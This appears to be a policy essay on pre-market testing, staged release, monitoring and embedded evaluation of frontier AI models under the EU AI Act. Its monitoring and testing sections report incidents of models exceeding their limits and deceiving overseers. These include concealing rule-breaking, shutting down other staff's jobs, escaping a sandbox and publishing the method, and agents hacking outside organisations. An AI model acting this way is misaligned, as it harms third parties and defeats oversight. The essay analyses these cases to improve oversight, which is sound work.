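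Independent testers can reduce the risk of missing such a capability. Suppose a company's team and an outside team each have a 30 per cent chance of overlooking it. If their errors are unrelated, both will overlook it only 9 per cent of the time. In practice, their errors will be partly related, because the teams may use the same faulty benchmark or unsuitable settings. An outside team helps most if it brings its own tasks and methods.

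Outsiders also have less reason to publish only the most convenient number. METR reported all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained why it trusted none of them. But its independence was limited because it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

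Safety margins help protect against errors that testers miss. Testers can check for a margin by asking whether a somewhat more capable model would also be safe. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating beyond human control. METR later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model to be the kind of incremental improvement it had already considered low-risk. A finding that covers the next few steps of development is less likely to be out of date when a new version appears.

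A company can also act before the measured result reaches a threshold, as the one in the invented example did at three quarters of each threshold. It would have treated a model that took control of 14 per cent of the networks as tier 1. If better settings had raised that result by a factor of 2.9, as they did OpenAI's games score, the true figure would have been about 40 per cent, well inside tier 2. A company testing its own model is less likely to use such unsuitable settings. Still, a margin of a quarter protects only against small mistakes, and a company relying on it needs evidence that its mistakes are small.

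### Whether companies spend enough time on it

At an industry summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Virkkunen complained that, because of global competition, companies "are not investing enough time and resources really to test their models", according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. TVN24 reported that she had also seen incidents in which developers could not control their own services.

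Her complaint was general, but some older evidence supports it. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving some evaluators less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. A tester called the change reckless. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to automated tools and tests of nearly finished models. The report predates both the Code and the Act's duties for these models, so it is evidence of pressure on testers but not of a breach of the rules.

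More testing time would help with several of these weaknesses. Ten times as many runs without a failure lower the upper bound on the failure rate to a tenth, and testers with an extra month can try other settings and read the runs for signs of cheating. But more time will not fix a benchmark that rejects correct answers unless someone uses that time to check the benchmark.

A provider that held a model back for a laboratory trial as long as the one by Hong and colleagues would also wait most of a year for a result that might still be inconclusive. If the provider released the model in the meantime, customers would have been using it for months by the time the result arrived.

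## Testing a model whose uses are not known in advance

A provider has to decide what to test without knowing what people will use the model for. Makers of most other products avoid this difficulty, but a model provider could still face it after a year of testing with sound benchmarks and suitable settings.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Ordinary product testing starts with how people are likely to use the product. A ladder manufacturer checks that its ladder carries a person climbing it and what happens when someone stands on the top rung, because people do that even when the label warns against it. It doesn't test whether the ladder can serve as a bridge between two roofs.

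The AI Act applies this method to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends and describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, "including the specific context and conditions of use". It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

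The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9* bases a procedure on these definitions. Suppose the Dutch firm from the earlier example designs its hiring tool to sort applications for warehouse jobs. It first lists the known and foreseeable risks of that use, such as unfair rejection of older applicants. It then estimates the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the tool to choose managers. Before the sale, it tests the tool against metrics and probability thresholds that it set in advance to suit the intended purpose. It might require that rejection rates for equally qualified applicants over and under 50 differ by no more than two percentage points. After the sale, it adds any risks that appear in its monitoring data. The list may never be complete, but the intended purpose limits it enough for the firm to test for the risks on it.

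Both terms apply to AI systems, and a general-purpose model has no comparable purpose. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) says the concept of intended purpose "sits awkwardly" with tools such as ChatGPT that have no single aim. A provider can publish a list of permitted uses, but it can't predict everything that people will try. The Act defines misuse as a departure from the intended purpose, so without a complete list of intended uses, the provider can't list every misuse either. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) also criticises the definition for leaving open whether the intention that counts is that of the provider, the organisation using the system or a third party.

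CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. A lawyer at the firm William Fry told the magazine that this could be a "massive time bomb", since companies might become providers without realising it. The rule helps to settle who is responsible once the purpose has changed, but it doesn't help the underlying model's developer work out before release that it should test for CV screening.

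The legislators acknowledged this difficulty in *Recital 111* of the AI Act, which states that a model's full range of capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market" or when organisations start to work with it. This remark in the preamble concerns how to classify models. It doesn't make earlier tests worthless, and Recital 114 still asks for evaluations before release. But a model can gain users and tools after release even if the model itself doesn't change.

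### Four meanings of "unforeseen"

A problem may be unforeseen because the model has an unexpected ability, someone uses a familiar ability in a new way, someone adds an ability after release, or the harm appears only when very many people use the model. Testing before release is good at finding unexpected abilities but poor at finding harms that depend on the number of users.

Mythos Preview's ability to attack software surprised its developer, Anthropic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had tried several hundred times to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks and had succeeded twice. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded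 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts. Anthropic found this before it announced the model, so pre-market testing can find an unexpected capability. But the company already had a test for this skill. Developers can't design a test for a skill they haven't thought of, and open-ended exploration may not find it.

A familiar ability can cause problems in a new use, as happened in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. In 2023 a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and his firm filed a brief citing court decisions that the chatbot had invented. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. OpenAI already knew that its models wrote fluently and made things up, and it warned users about this. A test could have measured how often the model invented sources, including in answers to legal questions if the tester had thought of lawyers, but it could not have shown which professionals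 would trust the answers without checking them.

Outsiders can also add abilities by connecting a model to other software. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and later that month an independent developer published Auto-GPT, a program that gave the model a goal, let it search the web and save files, and fed its output back to it so that it could continue on its own. With Auto-GPT, the model could attempt whole projects instead of only answering messages, though it often got stuck.

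Testers can anticipate some of this by building such software themselves. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview inside an isolated computer with a coding tool. One copy of the model ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, other copies each searched a different file, and a final copy checked the reports. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. These results describe the model together with that software, so they can't cover tools invented later.

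When many people use a model, the volume of its output can cause harm by itself. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions because it had received about 500 machine-written stories that month. Each story was harmless, so no test of the model's answers would have revealed the problem. Heavy use also makes rare failures more likely to occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that monitoring of early versions of Mythos Preview found clear cases of the model covering up its own rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million sessions with the company's coding tool. If the true rate were one in a million, 100,000 independent tests would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding even one case, but a service with ten million daily sessions would have about ten cases a day.

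### Whether testing beforehand can work at all

These difficulties can support a stronger conclusion, that evaluating a general-purpose model before release is pointless. The argument would run as follows:

1. Testers can establish that a model is safe only for the uses they test.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model before its release.
3. Some uses missing from the list could cause serious harm.
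4. Testing before release therefore can't establish that the model is safe.
5. A test that can't establish that a product is safe is not worth requiring.
6. The law therefore shouldn't require such tests.

The premise about listing uses is true, and the examples above make the premise about serious harm plausible. But the opening premise is too strong, because many uses can require the same capability. A model that can't find flaws in software can't find them for anyone, including a ransom gang or a foreign intelligence service. If testers bring out everything the model can do and establish that it can't find such flaws, they don't need to know who will ask it to or why. The interim conclusion therefore holds only in a weaker form, that testing can't establish that a model is safe in every use.

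The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which is also the least convincing. The tests of Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a reason not to sell the model to everyone, even though they did not establish that it was safe in all uses. Tests that miss some dangers are still worth running, as long as no one treats a pass as proof that the model is safe.

### Medicines in untested uses

People have long used some medicines in ways that nobody had tested. Regulators authorise a medicine for particular conditions, which are listed in its official product information. Doctors can often prescribe it for other conditions, under national rules and on their own professional responsibility. This is called off-label prescribing.

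Some off-label uses turn out well and others cause harm. In 2005 eye doctors began to inject small doses of the cancer drug bevacizumab to treat a common cause of blindness, before any large trial had tested this. In a large American trial reported in 2011, it worked about as well as a drug approved for the condition. In the 1990s, however, American doctors prescribed two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine, together, though the US regulator had approved each drug but not the combination. In 1997 doctors at the Mayo Clinic reported heart-valve disease in 24 women who had taken both, and the manufacturer withdrew fenfluramine that September, after millions of people had used it.

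So even the strictest form of pre-market control leaves some uses untested. The earlier trials were still valuable, because much of what they show about doses and side effects remains true when a doctor prescribes the drug for another condition. The results of a model's capability tests carry over to new uses in a similar way.

A doctor who prescribes a drug for a new use knows the patient, has professional training and can lose their licence, while most people who find a new use for a chatbot have no such training and answer to nobody. However, a provider that runs a model on its own servers can observe nearly every use, whereas drug companies depend on doctors and patients to report side effects, and many never do.

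### Testing capabilities and imagining attacks

Developers already avoid part of the problem by testing for dangerous capabilities and working backwards from harm. They ask what someone would need to cause a catastrophe and whether the model supplies it, rather than what customers will do with the model. The Code of Practice requires this kind of reasoning for its four compulsory risks.

Anthropic's biological weapons assessment of Mythos Preview, for example, distinguishes between helping people with basic scientific training make known weapons and helping more capable teams create new ones, with consequences far worse than COVID-19. To test for the more severe danger, Anthropic had experts compare the model with human specialists. It also asked biology PhD graduates to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. All their plans had critical shortcomings, as did those the model produced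 on its own, while experts consistently wrote largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not capable enough to be a serious help in creating new weapons.

This method requires someone to think of the right scenario, but not to predict the model's ordinary uses. The assessment doesn't measure the harm itself, which depends partly on an attacker's hands-on laboratory skill and the difficulty of getting materials. Anthropic acknowledges that these factors are hard to quantify. The model also scored so highly on many of the company's most objective tests that they could no longer measure further progress, so the company had to rely more on trends and its staff's opinions.

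Testing for catastrophic abilities also misses more ordinary harms. The invented court decisions and the flood of short stories required no skill that anyone would have called dangerous.

### Limits on use, and people who change the model

A provider that can't test every use can try to prevent the untested ones. It can forbid them in its terms, filter requests, or sell some functions only to customers whose identity it has checked.

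Contracts work best on customers with something to lose. A hospital that breaks its supplier's terms could lose access and be sued, but those risks don't deter a criminal using a stolen credit card. Filters also stop people who ignore contracts, but they have trouble with requests that could serve either defense or attack, such as "Find the flaw in this program." Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for the general release of a model with Mythos's hacking skills.

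Limits also fail when someone else changes the model. Providers may offer models through an online interface or as a download, and others may fine-tune them into new models, according to the preamble text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*. Legal duties don't automatically follow every change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification creates a new model. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

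In May 2025 White & Case criticised the lack of a clear line. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 then supplied an indicative one: the modification should use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. For the American company's invented model, a third of 1.2 × 10^25 operations is 4 × 10^24. Now suppose a customer fine-tunes that model on a million tokens of text so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. By the same rule of thumb as before, this takes about

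6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^6 = 1.2 × 10^18 operations,

less than a three-millionth of the indicative line. The figure makes sense as a way to spare small firms that adapt a model to their own documents. It is a poor measure of danger, because removing a safeguard takes far less computation than building a capability. If the customer doesn't count as a provider, it has no duty under Article 55 to evaluate the altered model, and only the original company's tests could have anticipated the change.

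### Mythos Preview and release in stages

A company can also give a model to a few users first and add more as it learns how they use it. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Mythos was the first model a major developer had held back as too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it to about 50 partner organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic said its own safety policy did not require the restriction. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services.

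According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by late May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Confirming, reporting and repairing the flaws had become slower than finding them, and the people doing that work couldn't keep up. The partners' work revealed this lag, which a laboratory benchmark of how fast the model finds flaws could not have shown.

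Outsiders could verify little of this. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move", objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic withheld the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It has also published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, so that people can later check when it had them. Security contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of 198 reports they reviewed, but Anthropic hired the contractors. AISI, which is independent of Anthropic, found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models, but its tests used simulated attacks, so they don't show whether Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws in real software.

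The programme revealed much less about how the general public would use the model. The partners were mostly skilled defenders at large organisations, and their contracts ruled out nearly all uses other than defence. Unlike criminals, they had little reason to try to break the model's safeguards. Staged access is like a drug trial with only young, healthy volunteers, in that the results are valid but don't cover the people most likely to have problems.

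People outside the programme reportedly got around the restriction. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed a report that a few members of a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. If the report is right, Anthropic had not chosen these users, so it was only by luck that they were harmless.

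In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. Anthropic reported that its cyber safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that three days later the US government ordered the company to take both Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos model offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. Two months of restricted access had not shown whether the safeguards would hold up in public use, because the partners had used a different product under different conditions. At least some access had resumed by September. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was examining the successor, Mythos 5, though nobody had said in which configuration.

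A company that releases a model in stages also chooses who can protect themselves first. European authorities waited longer than the partners to see any version. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* described the first partners as mainly American companies, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported only in June that ENISA would join.

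Releasing a model in stages doesn't necessarily postpone the provider's legal duties. The Act's definition of "placing on the market" sets no minimum number of customers, so a release to a handful of European companies would probably count. The evaluation should come before that stage.

### Monitoring after release

Makers of high-risk systems must monitor them after the sale, and providers of systemic-risk models have continuing duties too. The strongest evidence for monitoring comes from Anthropic's internal use of early versions of Mythos Preview.

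Anthropic first spent 24 hours running about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including a replay of a week of real requests from its programmers. Staff found no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own and recommended going ahead with widespread internal use, which began on 24 February. Monitoring then found a few dozen significant incidents, including the most worrying behaviour the company saw in the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job and it shut down everyone's similar jobs. In a behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

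Anthropic said the check had missed such behaviour because the worst incidents were rare and tended to occur in long working sessions, which testers find hard to imitate. The check also involved only a small group, who couldn't try as many different tasks as the whole company later did. In response, Anthropic changed the model's training several times and saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the final version. It kept the 24-hour check, which it planned to improve, because a quick test can still catch blatant problems.

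However good monitoring becomes, it can detect a problem only after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable if the result is a cancelled test job, but not if it is an epidemic. Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a model misbehaves in one session in a million, and an automatic monitor catches every case but wrongly flags one normal session in a thousand. Ten million sessions would then produce 10 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Someone would have to read them all, including private conversations, or find a better filter.

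A provider also sees only what happens on its own servers. It can see that a customer asked for a persuasive letter, but not whether the customer sent the letter to one person or to a million. Once the provider finds a problem, it must be able to change the model or switch it off.

### Models that nobody can recall

The US order against Fable 5 could take effect because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If a company publishes a model's weights for download, anyone can keep a copy, run it privately and fine-tune it. Contracts and filters then work only if the user cooperates, and the provider cannot see how the copy is used or disable it.

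Even staged access to weights can fail at the first stage. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy on a public forum. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 went better. The company published larger and larger versions over nine months and released the full model in November 2019, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If it had found such evidence, it could have withheld the remaining versions but could not have recalled those already published.

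Under Recital 104 of the AI Act, an open-source licence does not by itself excuse a systemic-risk model from its obligations. A provider that plans to publish the weights therefore has to test what others could turn the model into. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's "High" risk level. This answers the objection about later changes better than testing only the original model, but outsiders will have better methods and tools in two years, and the published weights will still be available.

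An advantage of open weights is that independent researchers can examine the model without asking the provider for access, and may find faults that it missed or preferred not to look for. They can warn people about a dangerous fault and develop defences, but they can't remove the fault from every copy.

How much danger an open release adds depends on what attackers can already get and how well others have prepared. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without effective safeguards. Holding back one model gives people time before that happens, but this helps only if they use it to repair their software. When Carlini and colleagues described their findings in April, fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws they had found were fully repaired.

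## Why market entry may be the wrong moment to test

Providers organise most of their testing around the day they place a model on the EU market. That day can be hard to identify, and it may never come if a company keeps a model for its own use. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. In OpenAI's case, most of the activity came from a model that no customer could use.

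### When a model is on the market

A company that opens its systemic-risk model to anyone in the EU through a chatbot or a programming interface has clearly placed the model on the market, even if its offices and servers are in California. It then has every duty the Act imposes on providers of such models. If the company blocks EU users and a few get around the block, it has probably not supplied the model to the EU market.

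When a company gives access only to selected partners, whether the model is on the EU market depends on where the partners are and what they do with it. An American partner that uses the model in the United States doesn't bring it onto the EU market. A European bank that uses it for everyday work probably does, even if it pays nothing. The developer could object that the bank is only helping to test an unfinished product. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, gives this some support, because it says that a manufacturer that hands over pre-production units for testing has not yet placed them on the market. But the guide isn't binding and mainly concerns physical goods, and a bank that repairs its own software with a model is using it as well as testing it. It is still unsettled where testing ends, and whether a model enters the EU market when an American partner's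 European staff log in.

The Act is least clear about models used inside the company that developed them. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing, and recital 97 would also exempt a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

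The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as placed on the market once a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for serving customers or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that uses an unreleased model to answer European customers' complaints must therefore already meet the Act's obligations for models on the market. The answer is less clear if the model only writes code for its successor. This work is arguably essential to a product, since the company may one day sell the successor in the EU, but by that reasoning almost nothing a developer does with its models would be purely internal.

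The case for applying the duties during training also depends on whether the company plans to release the model. Signatories of the Code accept that they should manage risks over a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release, and under the guidelines that lifecycle starts with the main training run. If a company later releases a model, the Commission can therefore ask what it did about risks during training. The case for applying the duties is weakest for a research model that the company never intends to release. The word "always" appears only in a recital, which can't override Article 2(8). The Code is a way of complying with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to models outside it.

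A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download has usually placed the model on the EU market, wherever it uploaded the files and even if the download is free. This may not apply to a student who posts a model as a hobby, or to a developer whose weights someone else stole and published.

A developer can try to exclude the EU through its licence, as Meta did with its Llama 4 models, which can process images as well as text. The licence grants no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, though it lets them use products that others have built on the models. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there becomes the model's provider. It would then have to assess a model that it didn't train, probably without the training records. The guidelines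 don't make clear whether a licence term is enough to exclude the EU market if the developer does nothing to stop downloads from the EU.

### Break-ins during testing

Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, during internal tests of the models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

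OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, to analyse the attack. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had taken part. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the company went through more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

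Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest incident was in April and that Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It informed the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The April break-in had therefore gone unnoticed at Anthropic for about three months.

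The two companies describe different failures. OpenAI said its models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks, for example by communicating through channels they were not allowed to use. Anthropic's models were carrying out hacking exercises as instructed, but they reached real systems and treated them as part of the simulation. Better model behaviour might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic also needed test computers without internet access.

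### What a check at release would have missed

Even a flawless check at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the activity (Underhill, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*), so the model would never have reached the check. The behaviour that led to the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

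Testing at market entry would be no better timed for the invented American company, which does plan to release its model. The company starts its full hacking evaluation on 19 April 2027. If the model broke out of the test network on 20 April and attacked a hospital, the attack would come 55 days before the executives decide on the release and 72 days before the launch. A regulator that examined the model in June could block the release, but the attack would already have happened.

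The testers would also have been following the Code when they gave hacking tools to a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. Such a test can cause the harm it is meant to measure, so a law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities must also require secure places to run them. The Code's security measures already include sandboxes, isolated environments that should keep a model from reaching other systems. There is still reason to run such tests despite the incidents, because without them customers or criminals might be the first to discover what a model can do. Release tests can also protect customers from dangers that do no harm inside the company.

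Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly against testing only the final version of a model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control arise during internal use, when a model might, for example, tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testing the finished model can't reveal gaps in that monitoring. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the attack on Hugging Face supports its point about timing.

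### Outside assessors inside developers

In embedded evaluation, as the European Commission describes it, qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could watch a model during training and internal use instead of receiving a finished version shortly before launch. The Code normally requires external evaluators with adequate access for their tests, but it doesn't require them to work inside the company.

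Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

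Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether models tried this in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from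 rewards. It will examine versions saved during that run, so it won't have to wait for the finished model.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Each assessor gets only the access its investigation needs. This may be enough to answer the questions agreed in advance, but an investigator with a narrow assignment is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to include.

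Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although the underlying behaviour had emerged in May. Even OpenAI's own staff, who had full access, missed the warning signs. An outside team may be quicker to raise an alarm because it has no product to launch, but it also needs enough people to read the records and someone in charge who will act on its warnings.

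### Hungary's plan for a public team

Hungary wants governments to take over part of this work. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The Hungarian news site 444 reports that the experts could join a developer's work during development and testing to assess the risks. It says they could also intervene if necessary, and even slow or stop the development of models they judged dangerous.

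Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary wants pre-vetted evaluators with security clearance, and a network of national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model. According to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, independent evaluators would have to be present in advanced AI laboratories.

The plan would give a public body the power to halt a training run, which METR doesn't have at Anthropic. METR can warn the company and, within limits, the public. Under the reported proposal, a developer could still begin training without permission and continue unless the team intervened, so it isn't a system of approval.

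EU digital ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, said that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that the EU should seek an international agreement. The response was mixed, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report. Anne Le Hénanff of France wanted Europe to help shape the rules for AI safety, and Liisa-Ly Pakosta of Estonia called for a global understanding of the new risks. Poland's representative stressed investment, and Germany's digital minister said Europe needed to catch up in building advanced models. In these reports, only Tanács endorsed a team with the power to stop development.

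Another announcement had added to the ministers' concern. Newsbomb reports that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the equations behind two encryption standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. If unreleased models can weaken the protection of other people's data, governments have a reason to care about them before launch.

The AI Office has begun more cautiously. On 27 November it invited experts to propose ways of conducting embedded evaluations at an online workshop in January 2027. According to the European Commission, the questions include how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data and incident records, and on what grounds a provider may delay or redact their reports. In its invitation, the Office doesn't propose a power to stop development. It also asks which risks such evaluations assess best, so it does not treat them as a replacement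 for all other tests.

### Objections to embedded evaluators

Evaluators may hesitate to criticise a company that chooses them and perhaps pays them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But the first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

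Voluntary access can also change from one model to the next. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, days before Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators.

Even if a regulator chose and paid the evaluators, they could still become too close to the people they work with. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which authorities station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. Unlike METR, those inspectors have the backing of an authority that can give the bank orders. Yet a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found excessive deference among its own bank supervisors. The AI Office's workshop may discuss rotating evaluators between companies and making them wait before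 they take a job with one they have assessed, both of which would be partial remedies.

Secrecy is also a problem in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

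METR was able to disclose that the redactions existed and list important evidence it could not discuss. A public authority could go further and read the full version, since Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and outside experts to protect trade secrets. But each additional person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Someone at an Anthropic contractor reportedly helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview, which supports Hungary's demand for vetting and security clearance.

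The Apollo agreement also restricts what Apollo may publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't suppress a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may report that the company refused to confirm something. But Apollo could find it hard to publish any detail about a problem that employees know about and never wrote down.

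The EU would also struggle to impose a team on companies outside its territory. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models mainly in the United States, where EU officials can't enter an office without the company's cooperation or American help. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos had produced nothing comparable.

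Access to the EU market gives the Commission some leverage. Medicine manufacturers in other countries let EU inspectors into their factories because they want to sell in Europe. The EU could similarly make embedded evaluation a condition for companies that offer any systemic-risk model there. A company that stayed out of the EU altogether would be beyond its reach, even if one of the company's internal models attacked European computers. This is the main argument for an international agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

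Finding enough experts may be just as hard. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed the Office's recruiting difficulties to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all member states. Key posts, including head of the safety unit, were vacant at the time. A permanent team inside every major developer would compete for the same small group of specialists, so the EU would probably have to rely partly on organisations such as METR and Apollo.

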